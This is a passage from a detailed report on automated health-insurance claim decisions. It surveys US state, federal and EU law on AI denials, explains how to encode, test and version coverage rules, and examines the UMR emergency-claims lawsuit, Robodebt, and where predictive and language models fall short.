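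| Washington | 11 June 2026 | Prior authorization denials for medical necessity | Much the same as California | Yes, on the same condition |
| Indiana | 1 July 2026 | Downcoding based on medical necessity | A person first reviews the medical record | Yes |
| Iowa | 1 July 2026 for AI, 1 January 2027 for clinicians | Prior authorization | AI is not the sole basis; later, a clinician in a similar specialty decides and signs | Yes |
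| Georgia | 1 January 2027 | Adverse determinations in utilization review | A clinical peer participates in the review | Yes, easily |
| Colorado | 1 January 2027 | Denials and delays for medical necessity | A qualified person independently approves the result | Yes |
| Utah | 1 January 2027 | Prior authorization denials on clinical grounds | The decider uses independent medical judgement, with one exception | Only if the reviewer forms her own view |

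Indiana sets the lowest qualifications for reviewers. According to Mondaq (2026), the reviewer may be any "human employee or contractor" who has read the patient's medical record. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) describes the same law as requiring a health care professional, so an insurer should check the statute before assigning reviewers. Either way, somebody has to open the record, which a doctor signing PxDx denials in batches did not do. Indiana also bars providers from using AI to submit a claim unless a provider or someone else who helped prepare the claim has reviewed it.

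The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 444* (2026) bars software from issuing an adverse determination until a person has conducted a review "in which a clinical peer participates". The act doesn't define participation, so the peer's role may be small. It also says software may not "supersede" the peer's judgement, but that doesn't prevent a peer from glancing at a finished denial and agreeing with it. RISE Health summarises the rule as requiring a licensed provider's "review and approval", which is stronger than the text.

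Iowa's law takes effect in two stages. The clause on AI, effective 1 July 2026, says AI may not be the "sole basis" for denying, delaying or downgrading a request on grounds of medical necessity. The section on clinicians applies only to requests made from 1 January 2027. Until then, an Iowa insurer could arguably comply by adding almost any second basis to the software's conclusion. Some summaries suggest the law already does more. The National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026), for example, gives 1 July 2026 as the effective date and describes the specialist reviewers as part of the same package.

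From January the Iowa reviewer must practise in the same or a similar specialty as the requesting provider, sign the written reasons and, if the provider asks, discuss the denial within seven business days. A different clinician must hear any appeal. The act explicitly requires clinicians to consider the patient's medical records only for appeals. A batch-signing system depends on that kind of gap, though perhaps lawmakers thought it obvious that a specialist would read the file the first time.

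California restricts software more tightly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1120* (2024) kept the state's rule that only licensed clinicians may deny care as medically unnecessary, and added that software "shall not deny, delay, or modify" care based "in whole or in part" on medical necessity. The clinician must decide by considering the requesting provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The Kansas researchers describe the act as a ban on using AI as the "sole means" of denial, but that phrase is Washington's, and California's prohibition is broader.

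An insurer might use a model to send promising requests to a fast queue and doubtful ones to a slow queue. If the model sorts by how necessary the care looks, patients in the slow queue are waiting because of a software judgement about medical necessity, even though no software has denied their requests. California seems to prohibit this kind of delay. Iowa and Washington prohibit it only when AI is the sole basis or sole means of the delay.

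California's act is less clear about approvals. It reserves a "determination of medical necessity" to clinicians, and approving surgery as necessary seems to be one. But elsewhere it lets plan personnel approve requests, and it lists the information on which a software tool must base "its determination". The act most likely lets software approve requests but not refuse them, though the text isn't explicit.

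The laws also define software differently. California and Georgia cover any "software tool", which includes a fixed list of codes such as PxDx. Washington defines AI as machine learning and related technologies, but covers simpler systems in a separate sentence about algorithms. Iowa's AI clause applies to an "artificial intelligence-based algorithm or system", so a lookup table may fall outside it. An insurer that builds one system for several states would do well to treat all these technologies alike, because an unexplained refusal is no better for the patient when it comes from an older one.

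Colorado's governor signed the state's law on 2 June 2026, after legislators cut it back considerably, according to Snell & Wilmer's *Colorado's Three-Front AI Healthcare Landscape Has Shifted*. The Colorado General Assembly's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2026) covers insurers, pharmacy benefit managers (companies that run drug coverage) and separate review companies, among others. In a fiscal note written before the signing, the Colorado General Assembly (2026) described the rule as barring denials that rest solely on AI output without "independent approval". This is close to an approval design, but it also requires the person approving to be independent. It is hard to tell how independent that person is if they see the software's conclusion first.

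Utah's law comes closest to what human-in-command design requires of clinicians. The person who denies a request on clinical grounds must exercise "independent medical judgment" and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source. That would cover a recommendation from a model, a nurse's screening note or a vendor's report. RISE Health and The National Law Review both leave out an exception to the independence requirement. A decider who doesn't know the patient's condition may consult a specialist who does, and then needs only to avoid relying solely on the specialist's recommendation. The exception makes some sense, since a general doctor has little independent judgment to offer on a rare cancer. But it also means an insurer could in principle keep generalists on staff and meet the rule by having them phone specialists.

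An Oklahoma bill, still pending in July, has weaker wording. It would require a "qualified human professional" to review each AI-assisted determination but, as Mondaq points out, it neither requires independent judgement nor forbids relying on the software.

None of the seven laws requires an insurer to hide the software's conclusion until the reviewer has reached her own, and none gives her power over the rule behind it. An approval design with qualified reviewers, full records and enough time could probably satisfy all of them, including Utah's. Batch signing would clearly fail in California, Washington, Indiana and Utah for the types of decisions their laws cover. The Utah and Washington rules on prior authorization would not have applied to PxDx, which handled only bills for past care.

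### Federal law and the limits of state law

Whether a patient benefits from any of this depends partly on who carries the financial risk of her plan. Two neighbours in California might have cards from the same insurer, but one works for a small firm that buys insurance, while the other works for a large company that pays its employees' claims itself and hires the insurer only to process them. State insurance law protects the first neighbour but generally not the second, because ERISA exempts self-funded private plans from most state insurance laws. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in self-funded plans, so Judge Drozd's ERISA ruling in the Cigna suit does little for them.

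ERISA requires "full and fair" review of every health claim, including administrative ones, so in that respect it covers more than the state laws. But KFF notes that no guidance or updated regulation defines the phrase for cases where an insurer uses AI. The Department of Labor sued one large claims administrator for automatically denying claims in bulk when the plans required it to judge medical necessity individually. The case settled, with a fund to compensate patients, so it set no general rule about how much review is enough.

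The federal rules for Medicare Advantage are more specific. Since January 2024, plans may use algorithms, but medical-necessity decisions must be "based on the circumstances of each specific individual", according to the rule quoted by the Kansas researchers. A physician or other health professional with relevant expertise must review denials. A plan could meet that requirement with an approval design, provided the reviewer examines the individual case. It can't end a rehabilitation stay based solely on a model's prediction from other patients' stays. In April 2025 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, did not adopt further safeguards it had proposed the previous November, but said it might return to the subject.

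Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, has no federal rule written for automation, but its managed-care regulations require "an individual" with appropriate expertise to make any decision to deny services. In traditional Medicare, CMS is testing AI in prior authorization for selected services in six states through a pilot programme called WISeR.

The Trump administration wants to limit state regulation of AI, which could affect some of these laws. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Department of Justice to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot pre-empt state law, though the threat of litigation may still discourage legislators. Congress could pre-empt state laws by statute, but a 2025 attempt to ban state AI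 regulation for ten years failed. The administration has since asked Congress for national standards that would override "cumbersome" state AI laws but leave general consumer protections in place. In May 2026, KFF considered the outcome uncertain.

If Congress does pass a statute to displace state AI laws, the wording of each state law may determine whether it survives. Utah's clause on independent judgement and Iowa's section on specialist reviewers don't mention AI, and California's older licensing rule applies however the insurer reached its conclusion. The federal statute would probably displace Iowa's "sole basis" clause more easily than these three provisions. An insurer that built its process around who makes the decision would then have less to redesign than one that built it around a definition of AI.

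In 2025 many insurers also pledged that medical professionals would review prior authorization denials involving clinical issues. The pledge is voluntary, so patients can't sue an insurer for breaking it. According to KFF, it also excludes administrative denials and refusals to pay for care already received, so PxDx could have run unchanged under it. The pledge could still help patients in self-funded plans, which states mostly can't regulate, if insurers apply it to the plans they administer for employers.

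### European law

In the European Union, the AI Act regulates systems that it classes as high-risk, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates certain decisions about people, whatever technology produced them.

Article 14 of the AI Act concerns how developers design high-risk systems. According to Bauer's summary in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system, which would be the insurer in a claims case, to assign oversight to competent, trained people with enough authority to carry it out.

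An approval design can provide the ability to intervene that these articles require. The reviewer must be able to reject the software's conclusion, but nothing in Bauer's summary requires the reviewer to examine the case before seeing that conclusion. Bauer reports that, under draft guidelines from the European Commission, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable in practice to overturn the output. The duty to stay alert to automation bias is harder to verify. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians read knee scans. Although they presumably all had the formal power to disagree with the AI, automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with its assistance.

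Neither article will apply to many claims systems, because the obligations depend on Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to decide whether people qualify for essential benefits and services, including healthcare, and to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. It also includes risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance. It does not name the handling of private insurance claims, including motor and home claims. A public body that uses AI to refuse a rehabilitation stay would therefore probably be covered, while a private insurer refusing the same stay would probably not be, unless the system also served another listed purpose.

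Oddly, the Act therefore treats the model that sets a privately insured patient's premium as high-risk, but not necessarily the model that recommends refusing her operation. None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027.

The GDPR already applies, and its Article 22 may matter more to a private insurer. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing to pay for an operation under an insurance contract would normally qualify. The article does not distinguish clinical refusals from administrative ones, so it covers many refusals that the American laws do not. It could apply to a software-only denial for a late form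 if the consequences for the patient were serious enough.

Exceptions apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the law authorises or to which the person has explicitly consented. Where an insurer relies on the contract or on consent, the patient can still demand human intervention, give her side and contest the result. Even where an exception applies, an insurer may base a solely automated decision on health data only with the patient's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it needs suitable safeguards in both cases.

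The GDPR leaves some room for national law, and Germany has used it to treat approvals and refusals differently. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows automated decisions under an insurance contract when the insurer grants the request. If the insurer doesn't grant the request in full, the decision can be automated only when it applies binding fee rules for medical treatment, and the patient can then ask for a person to intervene.

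Article 22 covers only decisions that are "solely" automated, so an insurer might try to avoid it by adding a person. Under guidance that European data protection authorities finalized in 2018, that person's involvement must be more than a token gesture, and she must have the authority and competence to change the decision. An insurer whose doctors sign denials in batches would find it very hard to meet that standard.

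In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated the probability that people would repay their debts and sold the scores to lenders. SCHUFA argued that the lenders made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, splitting the work between two companies would leave the applicant without protection.

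An insurer that buys medical-necessity scores from a vendor is in a similar position. If its reviewers nearly always follow the score, a court could treat the vendor's calculation as the decision and apply Article 22 to it, even though a person confirmed every refusal. The judgment concerned credit, and the Court did not say how often a reviewer must depart from a score before she is no longer drawing strongly on it. But under this reasoning, an approval design is safer if the insurer can show that its reviewers relied on evidence of their own.

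In February 2025 the Court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data, and that giving her a complex formula would not be enough. Where Article 22 applies to a claim, a European insurer should expect to owe a refused patient the same kind of explanation. This is much easier to provide when a person wrote the rule and another can explain how it applied to the patient.

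## Writing, testing and changing the rules software executes

Lawyers write coverage clauses for people to read, and software can't apply them directly. Someone has to turn each clause into conditions on data, and their choices can change who gets paid. The legal definition of a medical emergency is a good clause to practise on because it is short, many employers' health plans contain it, and one company's way of applying it led to a federal lawsuit.

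### From a clause to a rule

The source text appears in the US Department of Labor's *Complaint* (2023) against UMR, a company that processes claims for employers' health plans. Under the definition, the patient must have acute symptoms (which may include severe pain) bad enough that a "prudent layperson" with average knowledge of health and medicine "could reasonably expect" serious harm without immediate attention. Serious harm means serious jeopardy to health, serious impairment of bodily functions or serious dysfunction of an organ.

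Whoever writes the rule has to define its terms before looking at any data. The most important point to settle is when the test applies. A layperson has only the symptoms to go on, so the test depends on what the patient could have known when he decided to seek help, regardless of what doctors found later. A man with crushing chest pain meets the definition even if the cause turns out to be heartburn.

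Next she looks for data fields that match the terms. A US hospital's claim shows whether the patient was in the emergency department and gives codes for the final diagnosis. It also has a field for the patient's reason for the visit, which is closer to what the clause is about. Neither the diagnosis nor the reason for the visit shows how bad the pain was. The triage nurse probably wrote that down when the patient arrived, but the note stays at the hospital unless somebody requests it.

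Clinicians write the conditions as two lists. The first contains reasons for a visit that would frighten any sensible person, such as chest pain, trouble breathing or sudden weakness on one side of the body. The second contains final diagnoses that rarely occur without alarming symptoms, such as a ruptured appendix. A claim that matches either list meets the definition closely enough for the software to pay it.

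Ordinary English is often vague about how conditions combine. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, note that coverage criteria for cancer drugs often contain several AND/OR conditions. Suppose a plan covers a drug after "surgery and chemotherapy or radiotherapy". A patient who has had only radiotherapy qualifies if radiotherapy alone is enough, but not if the clause requires surgery in every case. A program will apply one reading to everyone, so the rule's author has to ask the people responsible for the clause which one they meant.

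A claim that matches neither list may still be an emergency. Two trained clerks could easily disagree about a woman who came in with a swollen ankle, afraid she had broken it. Applying the phrase "could reasonably expect" takes judgement, so the rule has to stop there and escalate the claim to a person.

That leaves missing data. If the reason for the visit is blank, a simple program will find that the blank does not match the symptom list and carry on as if the patient had no alarming symptoms. The author has to give blanks an outcome of their own. The finished rule looks like this:

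| Treated in an emergency department? | Reason for visit | Final diagnosis | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | On the symptom list | Anything, or blank | Pays the claim as emergency care |
| Yes | Not on the list, or blank | On the diagnosis list | Pays the claim as emergency care |
| Yes | Blank | Not on the list, or blank | Asks the hospital for the reason and applies the table again; escalates after ten days without an answer |
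| Yes | Not on the list | Not on the list, or blank | Requests the triage note and escalates |
| Unclear or blank | Anything, or blank | Anything, or blank | Escalates |
| No | Anything, or blank | Anything, or blank | Leaves the claim to the plan's other rules |

Every combination of values falls in exactly one row. A short program can check this, which is worth doing because a claim that fits no row will get whatever default the programmer happened to leave.

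The table covers more claims than the clause does. Some patients with chest pain will have known from long experience that it was harmless, and the plan will pay their claims anyway. That coverage decision belongs to the policy owner, but a programmer may make it without telling her. The people who receive the escalated claims also need to be told that the clause requires them to consider what someone without medical training would have feared. A doctor, for example, has to do this even though she knows that most swollen ankles can wait until morning.

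### Controls on the rule

The policy owner is responsible for the whole table, including both lists. She should keep the clause beside the table so that anyone can trace a row back to the words it is meant to implement. If she can't find the words for a row, that row probably shouldn't be in the table.

Before the rule goes live, a clinician and a lawyer should each sign the table itself, because a memo about it can leave out a condition that matters. The clinician looks for rows that would treat some patients wrongly. The lawyer compares each row with the plan and the law, and checks that refusal letters give the reason the software actually used. Either must also be able to block the release, because an objection that is only advisory may be ignored even when it is right.

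The test set is a collection of cases with the correct outcome written down in advance. Some are real past claims, including denials that patients overturned on appeal. Past claims aren't enough, because in the files a patient who was wrongly refused and gave up looks much like one who was rightly refused. So the testers also invent cases, such as the man with heartburn, a claim with every optional field blank, and a claim whose fields contradict each other. If the software gets any case wrong, the rule doesn't go live until someone has explained why.

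Then the new rule runs beside the old one for a few weeks without affecting anybody. If the two agree on 9,700 of 10,000 claims, staff can read the other 300 and decide which rule was right each time. They should also read some of the 9,700, because a new rule often repeats the old one's mistakes.

Once the rule is live, the system stores its version number with every decision, along with the version of each list and that day's data values. The rule also needs an expiry date, perhaps a year ahead, by which the policy owner must review and renew it. If she does not, the software should stop using the rule to refuse claims and escalate those cases instead. A rule that only pays claims can reasonably keep running for a while after it expires, since stopping it would mainly create a backlog.

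The stored versions let an insurer undo a mistake. Suppose it discovers in June that version 7 of its duplicate-claim rule, in use since January, has been rejecting the bill for the second knee in double knee replacements. It can find every claim refused under version 7, apply the corrected rule to the stored data, and pay the claims that now pass, without waiting for appeals. It should also write to patients who have already paid the bill themselves. It will still miss patients who never sent in a claim because they had heard that the plan doesn't pay for second knees.

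This is a lot of work for an insurer with thousands of rules. It makes sense to require all of it for rules that can refuse, reduce or delay a payment, and to use lighter checks for rules that can only approve one.

### UMR's lists

The US Department of Labor sued UMR, a large claims administrator and subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, over bulk denials. According to the Department, UMR served more than five million people, and the suit concerned at least 2,136 self-funded plans. In the *FRCP 26(f) Joint Discovery Plan and Preliminary Pretrial Conference Report* (2023), which both sides filed that October, UMR denied the allegations. The case settled without a trial, so the details of how UMR handled claims remain the Department's allegations.

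The US Department of Labor alleged that, for about 371 of the plans, UMR decided emergency room claims by comparing the hospital's diagnosis codes with one of two lists, called "True ER" and "Sudden and Severe". If at least one code was on the list, UMR treated the claim as payable. If none was, UMR denied it without considering anything else. Yet the plans promised to apply the prudent layperson test. Under UMR's method, the heartburn patient's claim would have been payable only if the hospital had happened to use a code on the list.

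His denial letter would have given one of two standard reasons, both meaning that his plan excluded the treatment or service, although the plans had no exclusion for emergency care. He could have challenged the denial informally by phone, but UMR did not tell patients about that option.

Under its other, simpler rule, UMR denied every claim for urinary drug screening from August 2015 to August 2018, according to the Department. It told patients that the charges were "not considered medically necessary", though it had applied no test of medical necessity. In August 2018 it began to pay for screens done in emergency rooms and urgent care centres, after finding that 98% of the emergency room denials were overturned on appeal. It kept denying the rest. From October 2019 it gave a different reason in its letters, that it had asked the provider for more information.

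Only UMR controlled the emergency lists, and the plans that used them never saw them. The complaint doesn't identify the people who approved either rule. If the 98% figure is right, someone at UMR had strong evidence by August 2018 that the drug-screen rule was wrong. The company changed the part that the appeals had exposed, but apparently did not ask whether screens elsewhere, where patients may have appealed less, had the same problem.

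Legal sign-off should have stopped both rules. A lawyer comparing the plan with the list would have seen that the plan's test concerns symptoms and the list concerns diagnoses. An afternoon of testing with the heartburn case would have exposed the same error. The drug-screen rule could have been tested on any case where a screen was plainly necessary, such as an unconscious teenager with a suspected overdose, and the test would have shown that no such patient could pass.

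Correcting the mistake took much longer. UMR asked the court to dismiss the part of the suit about past denials. *The Acting Secretary's Response to Defendant UMR, Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss* (2023), the Department's reply, describes UMR as arguing that each affected person would have to bring an individual claim. The parties then settled. The US District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's *Consent Order and Judgment* (2025) required UMR to pay, or cause others to pay, at least $20.25 million. The parties agreed on a method for identifying the affected claims from UMR's data. Patients would get $68.85 for each drug screen, and more if they could prove they had paid more. UMR would also reprocess emergency claims for the plans that were still its clients.

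UMR admitted no wrongdoing and said it no longer used either rule. The judge signed the order on 19 March 2025, as Law360 reported in *Consent Order Worth More Than $20M Resolves Suit Against TPA* (2025). The first cheques went out on 17 June, according to ClaimDepot's *UMR $20.25M Insurance Claim Denial Class Action Settlement*, almost ten years after the earliest drug-screen denials.

The order lets UMR charge most of the money to its client plans, which would have paid these claims under a correct rule. But this means that UMR, which wrote the rule, bore mainly the administrative costs and a penalty equal to 10% of the drug-screen payments.

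### Robodebt

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to demand repayment from hundreds of thousands of people who had received welfare benefits. Officials set a rule and software carried it out, as happens when an automated system refuses a claim.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the rule. The software divided a person's annual income from tax records equally among the 26 fortnights and compared the average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department invited her to show that she had not under-reported. If she did not, it demanded that she repay the benefits she would have lost by earning the supposed extra income.

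Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She truthfully reports no income for those 13 fortnights. Averaging her annual income assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, so the software calculates that she failed to report A$13,000. The rule works only for people with steady earnings, which many people on benefits don't have. The checks went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people would have needed payslips from employers they had left long before.

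Robodebt also had the fault that the blank-field row in the emergency table is meant to prevent. The government had no record of what this woman earned in any particular fortnight, so it used an average. If she couldn't produce better evidence, it treated the average as fact.

In November 2014, before the scheme began, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", as LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts. The Department of Human Services, which had devised the scheme, continued to develop it. On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved it based on a submission that mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem.

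In July 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry, found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew about both omissions and was central to the wording. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that he had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officers while the submission was being prepared. It made a similar finding about Serena Wilson of Social Services, for intentionally misleading in 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government departments. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, the minister at the time. It made these findings on the balance of probabilities, and did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because the admissible evidence was insufficient for a criminal case.

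Almost any test would have caught the error, since one invented worker with six months of earnings is enough to show it. Legal reviewers caught it seven months before the end of the financial year in which ministers approved the scheme, but they had no power to block it. The ministers did have that power, but the description of the rule they approved left out its central step, "divide by 26". If they had been required to sign the steps themselves, somebody would have had to write that one down.

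Later checks failed too. Wilson misled the Ombudsman's office during its investigation, and in April 2017 the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. Tribunals rejected averaging in numerous individual cases, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, yet the scheme continued. Each decision was in effect a failed test case. A policy owner who treated it as one would have suspended the rule and looked for everyone else it had affected, instead of letting the department deal with one person at a time.

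In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, advised that aspects of the averaging process were unlawful. The government then stopped relying on averages alone, and later cancelled all the debts based on them and repaid what it had collected. The refunds could not undo all of the harm, and the inquiry heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

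### One mistake, thousands of cases

Both cases support a serious objection to human-in-command design. When software applies a rule that people wrote, a single misreading reaches everyone in the same position on the same day, whereas the mistakes people make deciding claims one by one are scattered, and some patients happen to get a reviewer who decides correctly. A caseworker looking at the woman's payslips would have seen the problem. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a passage in which the Royal Commission called the automation in Robodebt, "removing the human element", a key factor in the harm.

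Part of the answer is that neither system escalated anything before reaching an adverse result. UMR should have followed its comparison of codes with a question rather than a denial, and Robodebt left recipients to find the evidence. Escalation would have limited the damage but not corrected the rules. Escalating before adverse results also does nothing about bad approval rules, which can waste money on the same scale.

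Mistakes in a written rule are easier to spot and trace than mistakes in the habits of 200 reviewers, which nobody can read. Anyone who reads "divide the year's income by 26" can think of a casual worker whose income varies through the year. One invented case can test the rule before it affects anybody, and a search can later find everyone it affected. UMR told the court that patients should come forward one at a time, but it then agreed on a method for identifying the affected claims. If individual reviewers had misjudged those claims for their own reasons, there would have been no common error to search for.

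This answer depends on someone using these advantages. UMR's client plans never saw the lists, and Australian ministers did not see the step that made Robodebt unlawful. A written rule kept secret by the people who wrote it is probably more dangerous than a group of fallible reviewers, because it is just as hard to challenge and produces errors much faster. To benefit from writing down its rules, an insurer has to show them to people who have some reason to find fault with them, such as the employers who pay for the plan.

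### When a model takes the place of the rule

Much of this defence fails if nobody wrote the rule. PxDx and UMR's lists were crude, but a reader could see what they did. The software insurers are now adopting is harder to inspect, test and correct.

| What executes the policy | What people wrote | How they lose command | What would restore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | The conditions and outcomes | Nobody with a reason to object reads or tests it | Sign-off that can block release, a test set, stored versions |
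| Predictive model trained on past denials | The choice of past cases and a cut-off score | Nobody can correct one condition and leave the rest alone | Fresh clinical decisions as training data; a model that can only pay or escalate |
| Language model applying written policy | The policy and the instructions | The model settles questions that the policy left open, and may settle them differently next month | A model that only extracts facts, with a fixed rule to apply them |

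If the Department's account is right, a predictive model trained on UMR's drug-screen claims from 2015 to 2018 would have only examples labeled "denied" to learn from. A model that denied every screen would be 100% accurate when tested on other UMR drug-screen claims from those years, but that accuracy would show only that the model had reproduced the rule.

The policy owner can't correct a predictive model by editing a single line. She can change the training data or the cut-off score, but retraining may fix the results for drug screens and also change the results for other claims in ways she didn't intend, so she has to test everything again after every correction.

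To regain command, the person responsible for the system needs better examples to train the model on. Clinicians can decide a fresh sample of claims from the full record, without seeing the insurer's earlier decisions, and developers can train the model on those decisions. That person can also limit how the software uses scores, so that it can pay high-scoring claims but only escalate low-scoring ones. Testers can feed the model pairs of invented claims that differ in a single fact that shouldn't affect the result, such as the patient's postcode. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance*, a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), notes that many insurers do not document the accuracy of the models they use or test them for bias. Even a well-tested model can't give a patient a reason for a refusal, so it shouldn't refuse claims.

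A language model could address this problem by applying a policy written in plain English, which both the policy owner and the patient can read, but it may also make judgements that the owner meant to leave to a person. The emergency clause, for example, has a gap at "could reasonably expect", where the decision table escalates. A language model asked whether the woman with the swollen ankle qualifies will usually produce an answer and a fluent explanation, and the output may not show that the model made that judgement itself.

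The same input to a model can also produce different outputs on different runs, and a provider's update can alter the model's behaviour without any change by the company that uses it, as Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Assurance*. They work for Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy with an interest in selling this kind of testing, and their paper is general advice to businesses rather than a study of insurers. Still, the problem is real for anyone who relies on stored versions, because a record of "policy version 7" does not identify what happened to a claim if the model that interpreted version 7 has changed.

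There is little evidence on how reliably language models apply coverage criteria today. Seo and colleagues, who set out to build a benchmark for cancer drug coverage, observed that nobody had systematically evaluated how reliably these models reason through such criteria. Other recent figures concern the requests that doctors send to insurers. HMP Global Learning Network's *Large Language Model Shows Promise* summarises a test in which ChatGPT-5 wrote prior authorization letters for 29 invented or sample kidney-disease scenarios. Assessors found strong clinical reasoning in 89.7% of the letters, but only 79.3% had the correct diagnosis codes. Most of the errors concerned the stage of the disease or contradictions within the letter.

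With only 29 scenarios, the true rate of correct coding could plausibly be anywhere from about 60% to 90%. ChatGPT-5 is more than a year old, and newer models may well do better. Writing a letter is also a different task from deciding a claim. But the gap between the two scores is still a warning for claims systems, because a well-reasoned letter could contain wrong codes. A reviewer who judged the letter by its argument could miss a wrong code, and the system would then apply a fixed rule to it.

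Small errors also add up. If a decision needs four facts from a patient's chart and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all four right only about 81% of the time, assuming the errors are independent. A test set should check each fact as well as the final result, because two errors can cancel out and produce the right result.

In the most promising arrangement, a language model reads the record and a fixed table determines the decision. The model looks for the patient's reason for the visit, copies out the sentence that supports its answer and gives that sentence's location in the record. It must be able to answer "not stated", which the table treats as a blank. The system stores the model's version and instructions with each decision, as it does for the rule. Badagi and colleagues recommend rerunning the tests whenever the model changes and continuously in between, since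 the provider may not announce a change. It helps to run each test several times and to escalate real claims on which repeated runs give different answers, though a model can also give the same wrong answer every time.

Insurers can also use a language model earlier, when they write the rule. It can draft a decision table from a clause, suggest other readings of an ambiguous "or", and generate hundreds of awkward test cases. Its draft may misread the clause in a plausible way, so the clinician and the lawyer have to check it as carefully as they would a programmer's. But they can take a week if they need to, before any patient's claim depends on the answer.

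## Escalating exceptions and staffing the people who decide them

A well-written rule excludes cases that need human judgement, but the software still has to recognise those cases. If it escalates too few, it decides cases that people meant to decide themselves, but reviewers won't have enough time to consider any of them properly if it escalates too many.

### What sends a case to a person

Seven triggers cover most of what a claims system needs.

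| Trigger | Example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applies | The surgeon requests a procedure too new to be on any list | A catch-all line at the end of the program refuses whatever is left |
| Rules conflict | One rule covers a knee brace after surgery, another excludes all braces | The program stops at the first match and never reaches the second rule |
| Data are missing | The reason for the visit is blank | The program treats the blank as "no", or a language model fills it with a plausible guess |
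| The model has low confidence | A scanned note is barely legible | The model misreads the note and reports high confidence |
| The case is unusual | A 70-year-old needs a new knee because of a tumour | The software checks only her age and the procedure code, which look ordinary |
| The outcome would be adverse and clinical | The rules support seven facility days instead of fourteen | The insurer counts seven days as an approval |
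| The claimant asks for a person | A patient disputes what the software found in her record | Nobody told her she could ask |

An insurer notices unnecessary escalations quickly because the queue grows and reviewers complain, but it may never find out about a missed one. Suppose a doctor writes "PT done" in a chart, meaning prothrombin time, a blood-clotting test, and a language model misclassifies it as physiotherapy with a high confidence score. The claim then appears to meet every requirement for a knee replacement, so the software approves an operation that the patient might have avoided. No reviewer opens the file, the patient doesn't complain because she got what her surgeon asked for, and the monthly report lists the case as a fast approval.

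A claimant's request for human review can catch some missed cases. Insurance Thought Leadership's *What Decision Rights Should AI Have?*, a trade article, argues that a policyholder who asks for a human should always get one. But people mostly ask after a refusal or a delay, so wrong approvals will usually surface only in the random sample that clinicians read. If clinicians read 200 of 7,000 approvals and find no mistakes, the true error rate is probably below about 1.5%, so there could still be as many as about 100 wrong approvals.

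### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing every case would be expensive, so the policy owner needs a way to decide when the software may finish one alone. A simple rule allows this when the expected loss from an error, *p* × *L*, is less than the cost of a review, *c*. Here *p* is the probability that the software is wrong, and *L* is the loss if it is.

Suppose a clinician who costs the insurer $120 an hour takes 20 minutes to review a claim, so *c* is $40, and a wrong payment loses $600 on average. The limit is 40 ÷ 600, or about 6.7%. A claim with a 3% chance of error has an expected loss of $18, so the software pays it. At 10%, the expected loss is $60, so a person should review the claim.

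This assumes that the reviewer catches every error. If she catches four in five, reviewing an error saves the insurer only $480 on average, and the limit rises to 8.3%. Careless reviewing therefore makes review look less worthwhile, though it might be better to give her more time. The software should use the amount at stake in each claim rather than the average loss, because the limit is 44% for a $90 test but about 0.13% for a $30,000 operation.

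The rule is much more misleading for denials, because a wrong denial costs the insurer very little. If 5% of patients appeal, as Cigna estimated for PxDx, and each appeal costs $200 to handle, the insurer's expected loss from a wrong denial is $10.

| Whose loss the insurer counts | Average loss from a wrong denial | Error rate above which a $40 review pays |
|---|---|---|
| Its own | $10 | None, since even a certain error isn't worth $40 |
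| The patient's, if she pays the bill herself | $600 | 6.7% |
| The patient's, if she goes without care and some patients come to harm | $5,000 | 0.8% |

On the first line, an insurer could correctly calculate that it should never review a denial. The last line depends on putting a price on pain, disability or an early death, and reasonable people will disagree about the figure. The sensible course is to use the formula only to decide which approvals and payments the software may complete, and to send clinical refusals to a clinician whatever the result.

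### EviCore's dial

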